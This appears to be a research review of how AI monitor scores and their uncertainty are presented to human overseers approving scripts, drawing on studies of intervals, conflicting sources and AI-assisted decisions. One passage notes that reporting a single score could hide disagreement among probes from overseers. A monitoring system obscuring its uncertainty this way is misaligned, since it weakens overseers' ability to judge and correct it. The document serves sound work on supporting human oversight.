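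A developer who chooses a worst-case report presumably wants overseers to be careful, but the main server's approval threshold of 83% already allows for the greater harm from an unsafe script. Comparing the lowest score with that threshold counts the same caution twice. The original script fails either way. But if a script had scores of 99%, 97% and 80%, which average 92%, the overseer would block it because of the 80%, even though rejecting it would lose 1.84 hours on average, compared with 0.8 for approving it.

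## Advice, statistics and weather forecasts with intervals

Adding an interval to a best estimate reduces trust in the source only a little and makes people slightly more likely to follow the advice, even when the advice is worthless. These findings come from studies of news statistics, sports predictions and forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. A range could improve an overseer's trust in a figure, use of it or final decision while making another of these worse.

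### What an interval adds to a forecast

Most of these studies used outcome intervals, like the "1–4 mm of rain" that *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* contrasts with a "70% chance of rain". An outcome interval can give information about risk that the best estimate leaves out. For example, a gardener might need half an hour to cover a bed of seedlings and 5 hours to replant it after a frost. If the forecast gives only a low of 2 degrees Celsius, the gardener will probably leave the bed uncovered. But if the forecast includes a 90% interval of -1 to 5 degrees, and its errors follow a bell curve, the chance of frost is about 14%. Leaving the bed uncovered would then lead to 0.7 hours of replanting on average, which is more than the half hour needed to cover it, so the bed is worth covering.

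A system that reports "70% likely to be safe" has already given the overseer the equivalent of that 14%. The range "35% to 95%" also shows how uncertain the probability itself is, which mainly helps the overseer decide whether to investigate. So if outcome intervals improve decisions, that supports reporting "70%" instead of "safe" more than it supports reporting "35% to 95%" instead of "70%".

Findings about trust probably carry over more easily, because people can react to an admission of uncertainty without working out what kind of uncertainty it is. But in nearly all the studies of trust and advice, people saw the best estimate alongside the interval, so the studies are closer to tests of "70%, with a range of 35% to 95%" than of the range alone.

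### Trust in a figure and trust in its source

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In one of them, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming since 1880. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. One group saw only that number, another also saw "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average trust across the three topics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

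| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number that "could be somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust in the number with a range could be due to chance. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments, they found that the range lowered trust in the number by about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague sentence. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. People did notice the range, since they rated the number as more uncertain.

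Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who had never thought of unemployment figures as uncertain have learned that the figures are less exact than they assumed. Similarly, an overseer who trusts "70%" a little less after seeing that the candidates range from 35% to 95% has understood the report. It would be worse if the overseer stopped trusting the monitoring system in general, including on scripts where its candidates agree for good reasons.

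In October 2019, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test on the BBC News website. A live story reported that UK unemployment had unexpectedly risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Some readers saw "3.9%", some "an estimated 3.9%", and some "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, those who saw the range rated the figure as slightly more uncertain than those who saw the bare number (3.56 compared with 3.31 out of 7). Their trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist was not measurably different. The readers had volunteered for the survey and already thought well of the statisticians.

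This result does not show that readers understood what the range implied. The news was that unemployment had risen, but the range included the previous rate of 3.8%, so it might not have risen at all. Readers may have missed this, because the survey asked whether they trusted the figure but not whether they still believed unemployment had risen. An overseer could similarly trust an estimate of "70%, with a range of 35% to 95%" and overlook that the range includes the approval threshold.

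The width of the range had little effect. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people's ratings of how uncertain the number was did not clearly change. People trusted the number slightly more with the narrowest range than with the original one, but trust with the widest range did not differ clearly from either. Readers may not have known whether a range of 142,000 people was large for an unemployment figure. This finding may not carry over to probabilities, because an overseer knows that a 60-point range covers most of the scale from 0% to 100%.

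One version of the experiment did include a range on its own. It showed 1,200 people a news article saying that unemployment had fallen by "116,000", by "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" or by "between 17,000 and 215,000", among other formats. Compared with the single number, the range alone lowered trust in the figure by about half a point out of 7, while the range with a best estimate lowered it by only 0.1. This favors keeping the best estimate, but "116,000 (±99,000)" also lowered trust by about half a point, although it contains the same information as the best estimate with its range. The missing best estimate may therefore not fully explain the lower trust in the range alone, and readers may simply dislike some notations. No format significantly lowered trust in the civil servants behind the figures compared with the single number.

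Van der Bles and colleagues also tested a migration figure on 1,050 people chosen to represent the UK population. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figure less, but showing a range affected trust no differently in this group than in others. Nobody asked these readers where in the range they thought the true number was, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence that people lean toward whichever end of a range they prefer.

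### A percentage with a range in 12 countries

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, used a figure much closer to a probability. Between March and May 2020, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. If nothing else is known about a newly infected 75-year-old, their chance of needing hospital care is roughly 17%. One group also saw "(range between 10% and 34%)", and another read that the percentage could be somewhat higher or lower.

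| Change compared with "about 17%" alone, in points on a 7-point scale | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| With "range between 10% and 34%" | -0.15 | -0.06 (could be chance) |
| With "it could be somewhat higher or lower" | -0.26 | -0.12 |

These effects are tiny, and it took a very large sample to detect them. They also varied little between countries, though the range lowered trust in the figure more in South Korea than elsewhere. Kerr and colleagues caution against attributing this to a national dislike of uncertainty, because Japan and France also score high on the index that measures it and didn't show the effect.

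A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, compared an estimate of daily deaths in the past week with a forecast for the coming one. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a wide range of 371 to 1,081. Neither range significantly lowered trust in the number or its source. The vague sentence again lowered trust in the number, but this time not in the source.

A developer who wants to warn overseers about disagreement among candidates should avoid a message such as "this estimate is uncertain". That wording gives no limit on how wrong the number might be, so an overseer may imagine an error much larger than the real one. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that stating the uncertainty in numbers helps because the precision makes the admission look less like incompetence.

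Studies disagree about how showing uncertainty affects trust. Kerr and colleagues cite another study from the pandemic in which people who saw a forecast of deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists generally. Joslyn and LeClerc, who study how people use weather forecasts, found that people trusted scientists' projections of temperatures and sea levels more when the projections came with a 90% interval. In the experiments by van der Bles, Kerr and their colleagues, admitting uncertainty never significantly raised trust. These researchers measured trust after a single report, before anyone could blame the source for an error.

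### Doubtful advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser can express uncertainty about the world or about their own judgement, and people react differently to the two. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), psychologists Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events and then rated it or chose between two advisers. In the sports studies, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), an adviser might predict that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game, or give them a 57% chance of winning. Another might predict that two basketball teams would score a total of between 197 and 217 points.

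People rated uncertain advice at least as highly as definite advice. When they had to choose between advisers, most chose the one who gave uncertain advice. But they thought less of advisers who began with "I am not sure". They also disliked it when an adviser who otherwise sounded confident added "probably".

A point estimate of 70% resembles the 57% in these studies, since a system can state it without saying it is unsure. People's reactions to a probability range are harder to predict. An overseer could read "35% to 95%" as a firm statement about weak evidence, or as the numerical version of "I am not sure". The studies used ranges of points and single probabilities but not probability ranges, so they do not answer this question.

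### Whether people follow the advice

People may like an adviser and still ignore the advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants to measure whether people followed advice when accuracy earned them money. In a typical study, people predicted the total score of an American football game and then saw a statistical model's prediction. One group might see a best guess of 45 points, while another also saw a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. Participants then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine their bonus.

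In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. In the sports studies that asked for a choice, the interval raised the rate of following advice by about 3 percentage points. The increase was larger, from 35% to 41%, in a study where people predicted the answers to an earlier survey.

These increases are small compared with how often people ignored good advice. In every sports study designed to provide good advice, the model's predictions were more accurate than participants' own. Yet without an interval, participants chose the model's predictions only 10% to 51% of the time.

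Part of the effect seems to come from people checking their own guess against the interval. Gaertig and Simmons separated participants' guesses inside the interval from those outside it. The table shows how much people followed the advice in four of the studies. The COVID-19 row shows how far people moved, on average, from their own guess toward the model's, and the other rows show how often they chose the advice.

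| What people predicted | Own guess inside: no interval → interval | Own guess outside: no interval → interval |
|---|---|---|
| Football scores | 24% → 27% | 56% → 61% |
| Baseball hits (random advice) | 26% → 28% | 46% → 59% |
| COVID-19 deaths | 43% → 37% | 49% → 56% |
| Survey answers (95% interval) | 32% → 28% | 36% → 46% |

People whose guesses were outside the interval generally followed the advice more when they could see the interval. Those whose guesses were inside reacted less. In the last two rows they followed the advice less, though only the COVID-19 drop was statistically significant.

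This suggests that overseers may read a wide range as support for what they already believe. Suppose an overseer skims the script and thinks it has a 90% chance of being safe. A report of "70%" is 20 points lower, which on the main server would change the decision from approval to rejection. A report of "35% to 95%" includes the overseer's guess, so the overseer may take it as support for approving. The same range would also seem to support a colleague who guessed 40%. Keeping the original guess may be wise if the overseer has read the script carefully, since the guess could reflect evidence that the system missed, but it is harder to defend after a quick skim.

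### Intervals around bad advice

Gaertig and Simmons also found that an interval makes bad advice more persuasive. In the baseball study in the table, the advice was random and participants' own predictions were more accurate on average, but adding an interval raised the share of choices that followed the advice from 31% to 35%. In another study, people followed good advice more often than random advice, but the interval's effect was about the same for both. That effect was small enough to be chance, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own.

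In the survey study, intervals labelled "75%" and "95%" both contained the true answer about 60% of the time. Gaertig and Simmons chose each best guess at random from five values: the true answer, 5 above or below it, and 11 above or below it. The "75%" intervals extended 5 or 6 on either side of the best guess and the "95%" intervals extended 7 to 10, so both contained the true answer in three of the five versions. People had no feedback that could have revealed this. They followed the advice equally often with either label, and they rated the adviser's predictions as more accurate when the same best guess came with an interval.

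Gaertig and Simmons think people may value an interval as a sign that the adviser has considered uncertainty, and care less about how much uncertainty it expresses. This makes a narrow range more dangerous when the candidates that produced it all follow the same misleading feature, because "94%, with a range of 91% to 96%" might look more careful than "94%" alone.

Showing people an adviser's track record has had disappointing results. In three baseball studies, some participants first saw the adviser's predictions for past games beside the results. This didn't change the effect of the interval. In two of the studies, it made people less likely to follow the advice, even though the advice in one of them was good. Seeing a model's mistakes can discourage people from using it, even when their own predictions are worse.

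### When a single number looks more expert

Most of the events in the advice studies involved chance, and that may be why people accepted intervals so readily. Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, proposed that experts look more credible with a single number when the answer seems knowable, and with a range when it seems to depend on chance. ("Aleatory" is the technical term for uncertainty due to chance.)

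In one study, 299 people compared two financial advisers. One predicted that an investment would be worth $6,000 in 10 years, and the other predicted $5,000 to $7,000. The more a person thought of the return as random rather than knowable, the more they favored the adviser with the range. The same pattern held for contractors' bids and climate projections, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 across the three cases.

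They also ran experiments that changed how people thought about the event. Participants read an article about either court settlements or weight loss, which presented the outcome as predictable with enough knowledge or as largely a matter of chance. Participants then compared an expert who gave a single number, such as a settlement of $5,000, with one who gave a range, such as $4,000 to $6,000. Those who had read that the outcome was largely a matter of chance were more inclined to choose the expert who gave a range.

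Another experiment compared a past basketball game with one due to be played that night. The 199 participants rated people who gave the total score as exactly 203 points or as a range, the widest being 140 to 260. For the past game, ratings fell as the ranges widened. For the upcoming game, participants preferred ranges that were neither very narrow nor very wide. The comparison is flawed because 203 was the actual score of the past game, and participants who knew it may have favored the exact answer because it was right.

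Judging whether a claim is true resembles judging the past game. Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, describe purely epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about whether something is true or false in a single case, which people attribute to missing information or expertise. "This script is safe to run" fits that description. An overseer may therefore accept a wide range for tomorrow's rainfall but take "35% to 95%" for a script as a sign that the system is bad at its job. A developer who wanted the system to look competent would have a reason to show only "70%", which would hide from the overseer that the candidates differ.

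The same preference could also count against "70%". The answer "203 points" was definite, and the equivalent for the script would be "safe". *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* reports that people give probabilities closer to 0% or 100% for events they consider more knowable. Overseers who think an expert should know whether a script is safe may be dissatisfied with any middling probability, with or without a range.

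Other results fit this explanation less well. An unemployment figure is also a knowable fact, but adding a range hardly affected trust in its source. In Gaertig and Simmons's survey study, the result was knowable because the 100 respondents had already answered, yet adding an interval made people more likely to follow the advice. In both cases the interval came with a best estimate, whereas Rude and colleagues' experts gave only a range.

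Whether people see both formats or only one may also matter. Participants in Rude and colleagues' studies judged single numbers and ranges side by side, while each person in the trust experiments and in Gaertig and Simmons's 2023 studies saw one format. Direct comparison doesn't always favor definite answers, since most people who chose between two advisers in the 2018 studies preferred the uncertain advice. *Supplementary File A*, which accompanies a series of investment experiments, offers some evidence on the effect of comparing formats. In one experiment, 246 people repeatedly decided how much of £5,000 to invest in funds whose expected growth was given as a single number, such as 3%, or a range, such as 1% to 5%. They invested an average of £2,371 when they saw a single number and £2,137 when they saw a range. When the researchers looked only at the first fund that each of 632 people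 saw in three similar experiments, they found no significant difference between formats. But the margin of error was about £250 either way, so a difference as large as the £234 in the first experiment remains possible.

The same supplement describes an experiment that fits less well with Rude and colleagues' account. Some of its 300 participants read that analysts could calculate a company's chances of success, and others read that nobody could. The texts changed how predictable participants thought returns were, but their slight preference for single numbers stayed about the same. This is only a rough test, because the text about predictable returns compared investing to rolling dice, which is a matter of chance with known odds.

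An overseer who uses one monitoring system every day will mostly see one format and may have little reason to compare it with another. A company choosing between two systems would see both formats together and might prefer the system that reports single numbers, even if the other reported the same scores more fully.

### Whether decisions improve

If an interval makes people follow advice more often, whether it improves their decisions depends on how good the advice is. Suppose all the overseers are inclined to approve the script on the main server, where a report of 70% implies rejection. Approving loses an average of 1.6 hours more than rejecting. If adding a range persuaded six more overseers in every hundred to follow the report, as in the survey study, it would save an average of about 6 minutes per decision. But if the candidates were misleading and scripts like this one were really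 97% safe, rejecting would lose about 1.6 hours more than approving, and the same change would lose about 6 minutes per decision.

An interval could also help people use advice more skilfully, for example by relying on it less when it is less certain. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Time Series Forecasts*, Leffrang and Müller (2025) showed 239 people an algorithm's forecast on a line chart in one of three ways. One group saw a single forecast. Another saw a 95% prediction interval, which is meant to contain the future value 95% of the time. The third saw an ensemble plot, which draws several possible forecasts as separate lines. The researchers found a U-shaped relation between how the chart showed uncertainty and how well people forecast, and they highlight the benefits of the prediction interval. Presumably, people's errors were smallest with the interval and larger with the single forecast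 and the ensemble plot.

That is some evidence against showing an overseer every candidate's score, since an ensemble plot also displays individual predictions. But three labeled numbers are much easier to take in than an ensemble plot's many lines. The prediction interval also had a coverage level, which "35% to 95%" lacks, so its benefits may not carry over to a range that runs from the lowest candidate's score to the highest.

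In *Anchors aweigh*, a Bank of England working paper, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues tested several formats for presenting inflation forecasts on experts and the general public. Fan charts, which surround a central forecast with shaded bands, did better than simple ranges, dot plots and box plots at conveying both the best estimate and its uncertainty.

The researchers then followed 1,600 people in the UK through four stages of new information about inflation. At first, single forecasts kept people's expectations slightly closer to the forecast than fan charts did. After forecast errors, people's expectations became significantly less anchored. Most of the other experiments ended before people learned how the forecast turned out and had to decide whether to rely on the next one. An overseer faces that decision after the first damaged server.

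## Ranges that come from disagreeing sources

Most of the ranges in these experiments came from one forecaster or one statistical office describing its own uncertainty. The script's range comes from disagreement between candidates, none of which gave a range. People react differently to disagreement and to imprecision, but experiments have produced conflicting results on which people like less.

### Two reports with the same ends

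Suppose two experts estimate the chance that the script is safe. Both might say 35% to 95%, or one might say 35% and the other 95%. In *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, the psychologist Michael Smithson (2015) would call the first case ambiguous, because a single message leaves a range of values open, and the second conflicting, because two messages contradict each other.

An interval report would show "35% to 95%" in both cases, but an overseer should interpret them differently. The agreeing experts both accept that 65% could be right, whereas neither of the disagreeing experts does. The agreeing experts probably need more information about the script, while the disagreeing experts may already have enough and one may have misread it, so the overseer might learn most by finding out why they differ.

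Some decision rules give the same answer for both reports. The worst-case rule, for example, uses only the ends of the range. But an overseer who has time to investigate, or some idea of which source to trust, needs to know which kind of report they have.

### Whether people mind conflict more than imprecision

Smithson's experiments, beginning in 1999, and several by other researchers found that people generally prefer sources that agree on a vague estimate to sources that give precise but conflicting ones. In a later online study with 395 usable responses, Smithson found that 84% of participants saw more conflict in two different single estimates than in two identical intervals. Conflict and ambiguity each made participants feel more uncertain.

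*Conflictive Uncertainty* (Zhu, Shou and colleagues, 2025) used almost exactly the two reports above. In the first experiment, 100 people imagined choosing a medicine, a gamble, a stock and a pair of headphones, and two bloggers estimated the chance of a good result. For half the participants, both bloggers said 30% to 70%, and for the other half, one said 30% and the other 70%. Participants rated the bloggers' credibility from 0 to 100. They then chose repeatedly between the uncertain option and one with a definite probability, until the researchers found the definite probability that each participant considered equally attractive. A second experiment repeated the medicine scenario with 195 people, who each saw both kinds of report.

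| Average answer | Both sources say 30–70% | One says 30%, the other 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility, first experiment | 41 | 24 |
| Credibility, second experiment | 51 | 38 |
| Equally attractive definite probability, first experiment | 45% | 38% |
| Equally attractive definite probability, second experiment | 41% | 36% |

People found the sources less credible and the options less attractive when the sources disagreed. Zhu and colleagues think people reason that only one answer can be true, so at least one of the disagreeing sources must be wrong. In the first experiment, lower credibility statistically accounted for about a third of the effect of disagreement on choices. But 36% of people in the second experiment rated the disagreeing sources at least as credible as the agreeing ones.

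In the first experiment, people treated the conflicting report as if the probability were about 12 points below the midpoint, compared with 5 points for the ambiguous one. If overseers subtracted the same amounts from the script's 70% average, they would treat it as 58% or 65%. In both cases they would still reject the script on the main server and approve it on the test server. But a script that averaged 60% would drop to 48% with the conflicting report and 55% with the ambiguous one, so the overseer would wrongly block it on the test server only after seeing the conflicting report.

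### Sources that sound certain

The preference can reverse when the outcomes are losses. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, asked 61 engineering students in Paris to imagine that they might lose €1,000. Two experts estimated the risk. In the imprecise version, both might say 0% to 20%, and in the conflicting version, one would say 0% and the other 20%. The students chose between this risk and various definite losses until the software found one they considered about equally bad.

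Participants would accept a definite loss of €221 to avoid the imprecise risk, but only €102 to avoid the conflicting one. When both experts agreed on exactly 10%, they would accept a loss of €146. The order was the same in a second experiment, with 61 usable participants in Rotterdam: €173 for the imprecise risk, €117 for the conflicting one and €135 when the experts agreed. All of these choices were hypothetical.

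Baillon and colleagues think that people give extra weight to an expert who sounds certain. It may be sensible to listen more to an expert who says 0% than to one who says 20%, since only the first has no doubt. The same seemed to happen at the high end of the scale. When they asked the Rotterdam students directly what probability one expert's 80% and another's 100% implied, the average answer was 91%, slightly above the midpoint of 90%. When the experts said 40% and 60%, so that neither was certain, the Paris students' choices showed no clear difference between conflict and imprecision.

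The answers imply a weight for each expert, though the experiments don't estimate one. The 91% corresponds to a weight of 55% on the certain expert. The Paris students treated conflicting estimates of 0% and 20% like a known risk of about 6%, which corresponds to a weight of 70% on the expert who said 0%. The 70% is less certain, because the choices in Rotterdam didn't clearly differ from 10%.

This matters for candidate truth features because probes can be overconfident, as Roger's were. Suppose three candidates score a script at 100%, 70% and 40%. The average is 70%, so the overseer should reject the script on the main server. An overseer who put 70% of the weight on the candidate that gave 100%, and split the rest evenly, would get 87% and approve it. Lowering that weight to 55% would give 80%, and the overseer would reject it.

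It isn't clear why Zhu and colleagues found conflict worse than imprecision while Baillon and colleagues found the opposite, because their experiments differ in several ways. Zhu and colleagues used gains and 40-point gaps, while Baillon and colleagues used losses and 20-point gaps, some of which included a source that was certain. Cabantous and colleagues (2011), whom Baillon and colleagues cite, found no clear difference between conflict and imprecision among American insurers, who deal with losses professionally. An overseer deciding about a script faces possible losses either way, so the strong dislike of conflict in the experiments with gains may not apply.

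### What readers assume about how the range arose

Researchers often treat the midpoint of a range as the neutral reading and call anyone who departs from it optimistic or pessimistic. Smithson objects that the best estimate depends on how the reader thinks the range was produced.

One of his examples involves trials with unclear results. Suppose a company ran 100 similar scripts in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. It found that 35 were safe and 5 were unsafe, and it couldn't classify the other 60. The share of safe scripts is at least 35%, and it could be as high as 95% if all the unclear ones were safe. Someone who thinks every value in that range is equally plausible would estimate 65%. But someone who assumes that the unclear scripts resemble the classified ones would look only at the 40 known results:

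$$\frac{35}{35 + 5} = 87.5\%$$

That is above the 83% threshold for the main server, so this reader would approve the script, while the reader who chose the midpoint would reject it. Neither reader is necessarily biased. Smithson shows that the same formula, lower end / (lower end + 1 − upper end), also recovers a bookmaker's actual estimate from a range that includes a profit margin.

When a range comes from candidate truth features, the sensible estimate depends on how much the overseer trusts each one. An overseer who answers "88%" might want the script to be safe, have unclear test results in mind, or have a good reason to trust the highest score. To measure wishful thinking, experimenters would therefore have to tell overseers where the range came from or ask what they assume about it.

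Most people seem to choose a best estimate near the middle of a range. Smithson reanalysed the international study of climate reports, in which people gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of what a sentence meant. The best estimate was within 5 points of the midpoint in 75% of cases and within 5 points of the formula's answer in 49%, with many answers fitting both. But these participants had produced the ends of the range themselves, so they didn't have to guess how somebody else had arrived at them.

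### What happens if the overseer sees every score

A developer could avoid the question of how the range arose by showing the scores separately, but the overseer would then have to combine them. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) found, in eight experiments with 7,334 participants, that people tend to average numbers but are more likely to treat repeated words as adding up to a stronger forecast. If two advisers say 60%, most people conclude 60%, but if both say "likely", some conclude "very likely".

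In one experiment that Chicago Booth describes, two financial advisers both said a stock was "rather likely" to rise. That phrase corresponded to 7 on the participants' ten-point scale, but over 29% of them chose 8, 9 or 10. Almost 90% of the people who saw numbers didn't go beyond the advisers' forecasts. The difference between words and numbers also appeared with more than two advisers and when people bet money on a football game.

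An overseer who averaged the script's scores would make the right decision on both servers. Converting the scores into words would be riskier. Suppose all three candidates score another script at 70%, and the screen shows "likely" three times. An overseer who concludes that the script is very likely to be safe, and takes that to mean at least 90%, will approve it on the main server, even though scores of 70% are too low for approval there.

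Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) found in *Combining verbal forecasts* that a second forecast with the same wording can raise or lower people's estimates, depending on the wording rather than on whether the probability is high or low. Their 597 participants took "a chance" to mean about 42% and "not completely certain" to mean about 52%. Yet hearing "a chance" from a second analyst made people think a stock was more likely to rise, while hearing "not completely certain" again made them think it was less likely. Repeated numbers also had a small effect in this experiment. A second forecast of "30–40%" raised the average rating from 4.8 to 5.3 out of 10, although it gave no reason to think the chance was above 40%.

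The order of the scores could matter more than the format. In another experiment by Teigen and colleagues, 477 people rated a stock's chances after one analyst's forecast and again after a second analyst disagreed. The final rating averaged 6.1 when the forecasts were "30–40%" and then "60–70%", and 4.7 when the order was reversed. Judging by the ratings people gave after seeing only one forecast, they put about five-sixths of the weight on whichever came last. If two candidates scored the script at 35% and 95%, that weighting would be enough for the order to change the decision on either server. Some participants may have thought the second rating was supposed to reflect only the second forecast.

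The problem largely disappeared in a further experiment, where people saw both forecasts before giving any estimate. They put the stock's chances at 50% on average, close to 48%, the average of other people's readings of the two forecasts separately. A monitoring system should therefore probably show all its scores at once, before asking the overseer for a judgement.

### Whether the scores are separate evidence

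If two sources have different evidence and both point the same way, the combined probability should be more extreme than either estimate, not an average of the two. Suppose half of all scripts are safe, and two independent tests each put the chance that a particular script is safe at 70%. Each test gives odds of 7 to 3, so the combined odds are 49 to 9. That is a probability of 84%, just high enough to approve the script on the main server.

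Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people notice if advisers share the same evidence. Their 241 participants estimated a tennis pair's chance of winning from two scouts' forecasts. In some cases both scouts had watched both players, and in others each had watched a different player. When the scouts gave identical forecasts, the second forecast moved people further toward certainty if the scouts had separate evidence, by an average of 0.38 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.22 if they had the same evidence. This happened whether the forecasts were in words or numbers. In earlier research, people had mostly ignored whether advisers shared evidence, perhaps because the experiments made it less obvious.

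Candidate truth features all come from the activations of one model as it processes one script, so they may share evidence. An overseer who treated the scores of 95%, 80% and 35% as three independent tests, and assumed that half of all scripts are safe, would calculate a 98% chance that the script is safe. That number is far too high if the features share their evidence. A developer who shows the scores separately should say that they come from the same model and should avoid calling them "three independent checks".

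### Hiding the disagreement or showing it

When sources disagree, reporting their estimates as a range may make an AI system look more credible, because the conflict looks like imprecision. The range also hides how many sources support each end, which matters unless those sources are near-duplicates.

The range is also harder to calculate with. According to *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, people did arithmetic more accurately with single probabilities than with words, but numerical ranges such as ".70 to .80" were no better than words. An overseer working out the risk of running several scripts would probably do better with single scores.

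Showing the scores makes the conflict easy to notice, which could reduce the system's credibility. In the last of Teigen and colleagues' experiments above, people thought analysts who gave different numbers disagreed, but analysts who used different phrases, such as "a chance" and "rather likely", mostly agreed.

Zhu and colleagues suggest restoring credibility by emphasising the sources' expertise. In their third experiment, people who had seen two strangers disagree about a medicine then learned that both were doctors. The average credibility rating rose from 39 to 55, about the same as for two strangers who had agreed on a range. But the sources in this comparison differed in both expertise and agreement. In the second experiment, where all the sources were doctors, those who disagreed still scored 11 points lower than those who agreed, so expertise seems to offset the effect of disagreement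 without removing it.

A developer can't honestly offer that kind of reassurance about candidate truth features, because they have nothing like the doctors' qualification, which was independent of the doctors' answers. The developer could still explain that the scores come from different ways of reading one model, and that nobody yet knows which of them, if any, tracks the truth. Overseers might then see the disagreement as one system's indecision rather than a dispute between experts. The experiments with bloggers and doctors don't show how overseers would react to that.

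## AI predictions shown with probabilities, intervals or sets

Adding a probability to an AI system's prediction has made people slightly more accurate in some experiments and no more accurate in others. In one experiment, 600 people judged cases with either a single AI probability or a spread of probabilities, and both groups did about equally well. But these experiments rarely made one kind of mistake worse than another, and an overseer's choice between approving and rejecting a script depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

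### Two earlier experiments

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers, to estimate the monthly rents of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's predictions. One group saw only the predictions. The others also saw a curve of possible rents, which was narrow, wide, lopsided or two-peaked. In the two-peaked curve, the prediction was in the valley between the peaks.

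People who saw the narrow curve gave final estimates closest to the model's prediction. Those who saw the wide or two-peaked curve still ended at least as close to it as those who saw no curve, though chance could explain the differences between groups. Staying near the prediction could be reasonable rather than a sign of misplaced trust, even for people who saw the two-peaked curve, which gave almost no probability to the predicted rent. If an apartment will rent for either $2,000 or $2,500 with equal chances, a guess of $2,250 is always off by $250, and a guess at either peak is also off by $250 on average. The researchers also gave bonuses to the people whose estimates were closest to the "true" rent, but they used the model's prediction as the true rent, so copying the model was the best way to win a bonus.

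Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, used three public datasets, covering census records, credit applicants and students. Participants read 40 short descriptions of people. For each, they chose between two answers, such as whether a student would pass or fail a class, and then learned the right one. In the first experiment, with 445 people, those who saw the AI's prediction with a probability were slightly more accurate than those who saw the prediction alone.

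The second experiment comes much closer to comparing "70%" with "35% to 95%". Half of the 600 participants saw a single probability, and the other half saw a spread of probabilities, drawn either as a plain range or as dots that showed its shape. Marusich and colleagues produced the spread by making 100 slightly altered copies of each case and recording the model's probability for every copy. The spread made no measurable difference to people's accuracy or speed, or to how well their confidence matched their accuracy, although the researchers had predicted that it would help. The dots did no better than the plain range.

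The ranges did no harm, but they had little opportunity to help or harm anyone in this task, because both kinds of mistake counted equally and the best answer depended only on whether the probability was above 50%. Someone who sees "60% to 80%" will give the same answer whichever end they settle on. The script's range is riskier because it includes the approval thresholds for both servers. The spreads also came from how one model's predictions changed when a case was altered slightly, whereas candidate truth features may track different things. Marusich and colleagues also used the true answers to check that the uncertainty estimates were good before showing them to anyone, and they say their method would be "reckless and naive" without those answers.

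### Recovering from wrong predictions

An overseer needs to follow an AI system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured these two skills separately. They gave 100 students ten difficult visual puzzles, each with eight possible answers, and paid them for each correct answer. Twenty students worked alone. The other 80 saw an AI system's answer, which was right for six puzzles and wrong for four. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model, a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the answer, or the system's probability for each option.

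In a second experiment, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, again with an AI system that was right six times out of ten. The table shows how often students followed correct AI answers and how often they rejected wrong ones and found the right answer themselves.

| What students saw | Followed correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
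|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: no AI | – | – | 24.6% |
| Puzzles: answer and written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

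On the puzzles, the students who saw only the AI's answer and those who saw the heatmap had accuracies between 53.5% and 60.5%. Their recovery rates were also between the two rates in the table. The AI's answer was clearly useful, but none of the additions to it made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

Students who saw probabilities recovered from wrong answers more than twice as often as those who saw explanations, yet their overall accuracy was only 3.5 percentage points higher. The reason is arithmetic. Since the AI was right on six puzzles out of ten,

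$$\text{accuracy} = 0.6 \times \text{followed} + 0.4 \times \text{recovered}$$

The extra recoveries added 8.5 points, but the students with probabilities also rejected more correct answers, which took away 5. With 20 students in each group, chance could explain both the remaining difference and the difference in recovery rates. The two groups also saw answers from different AI systems, so one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

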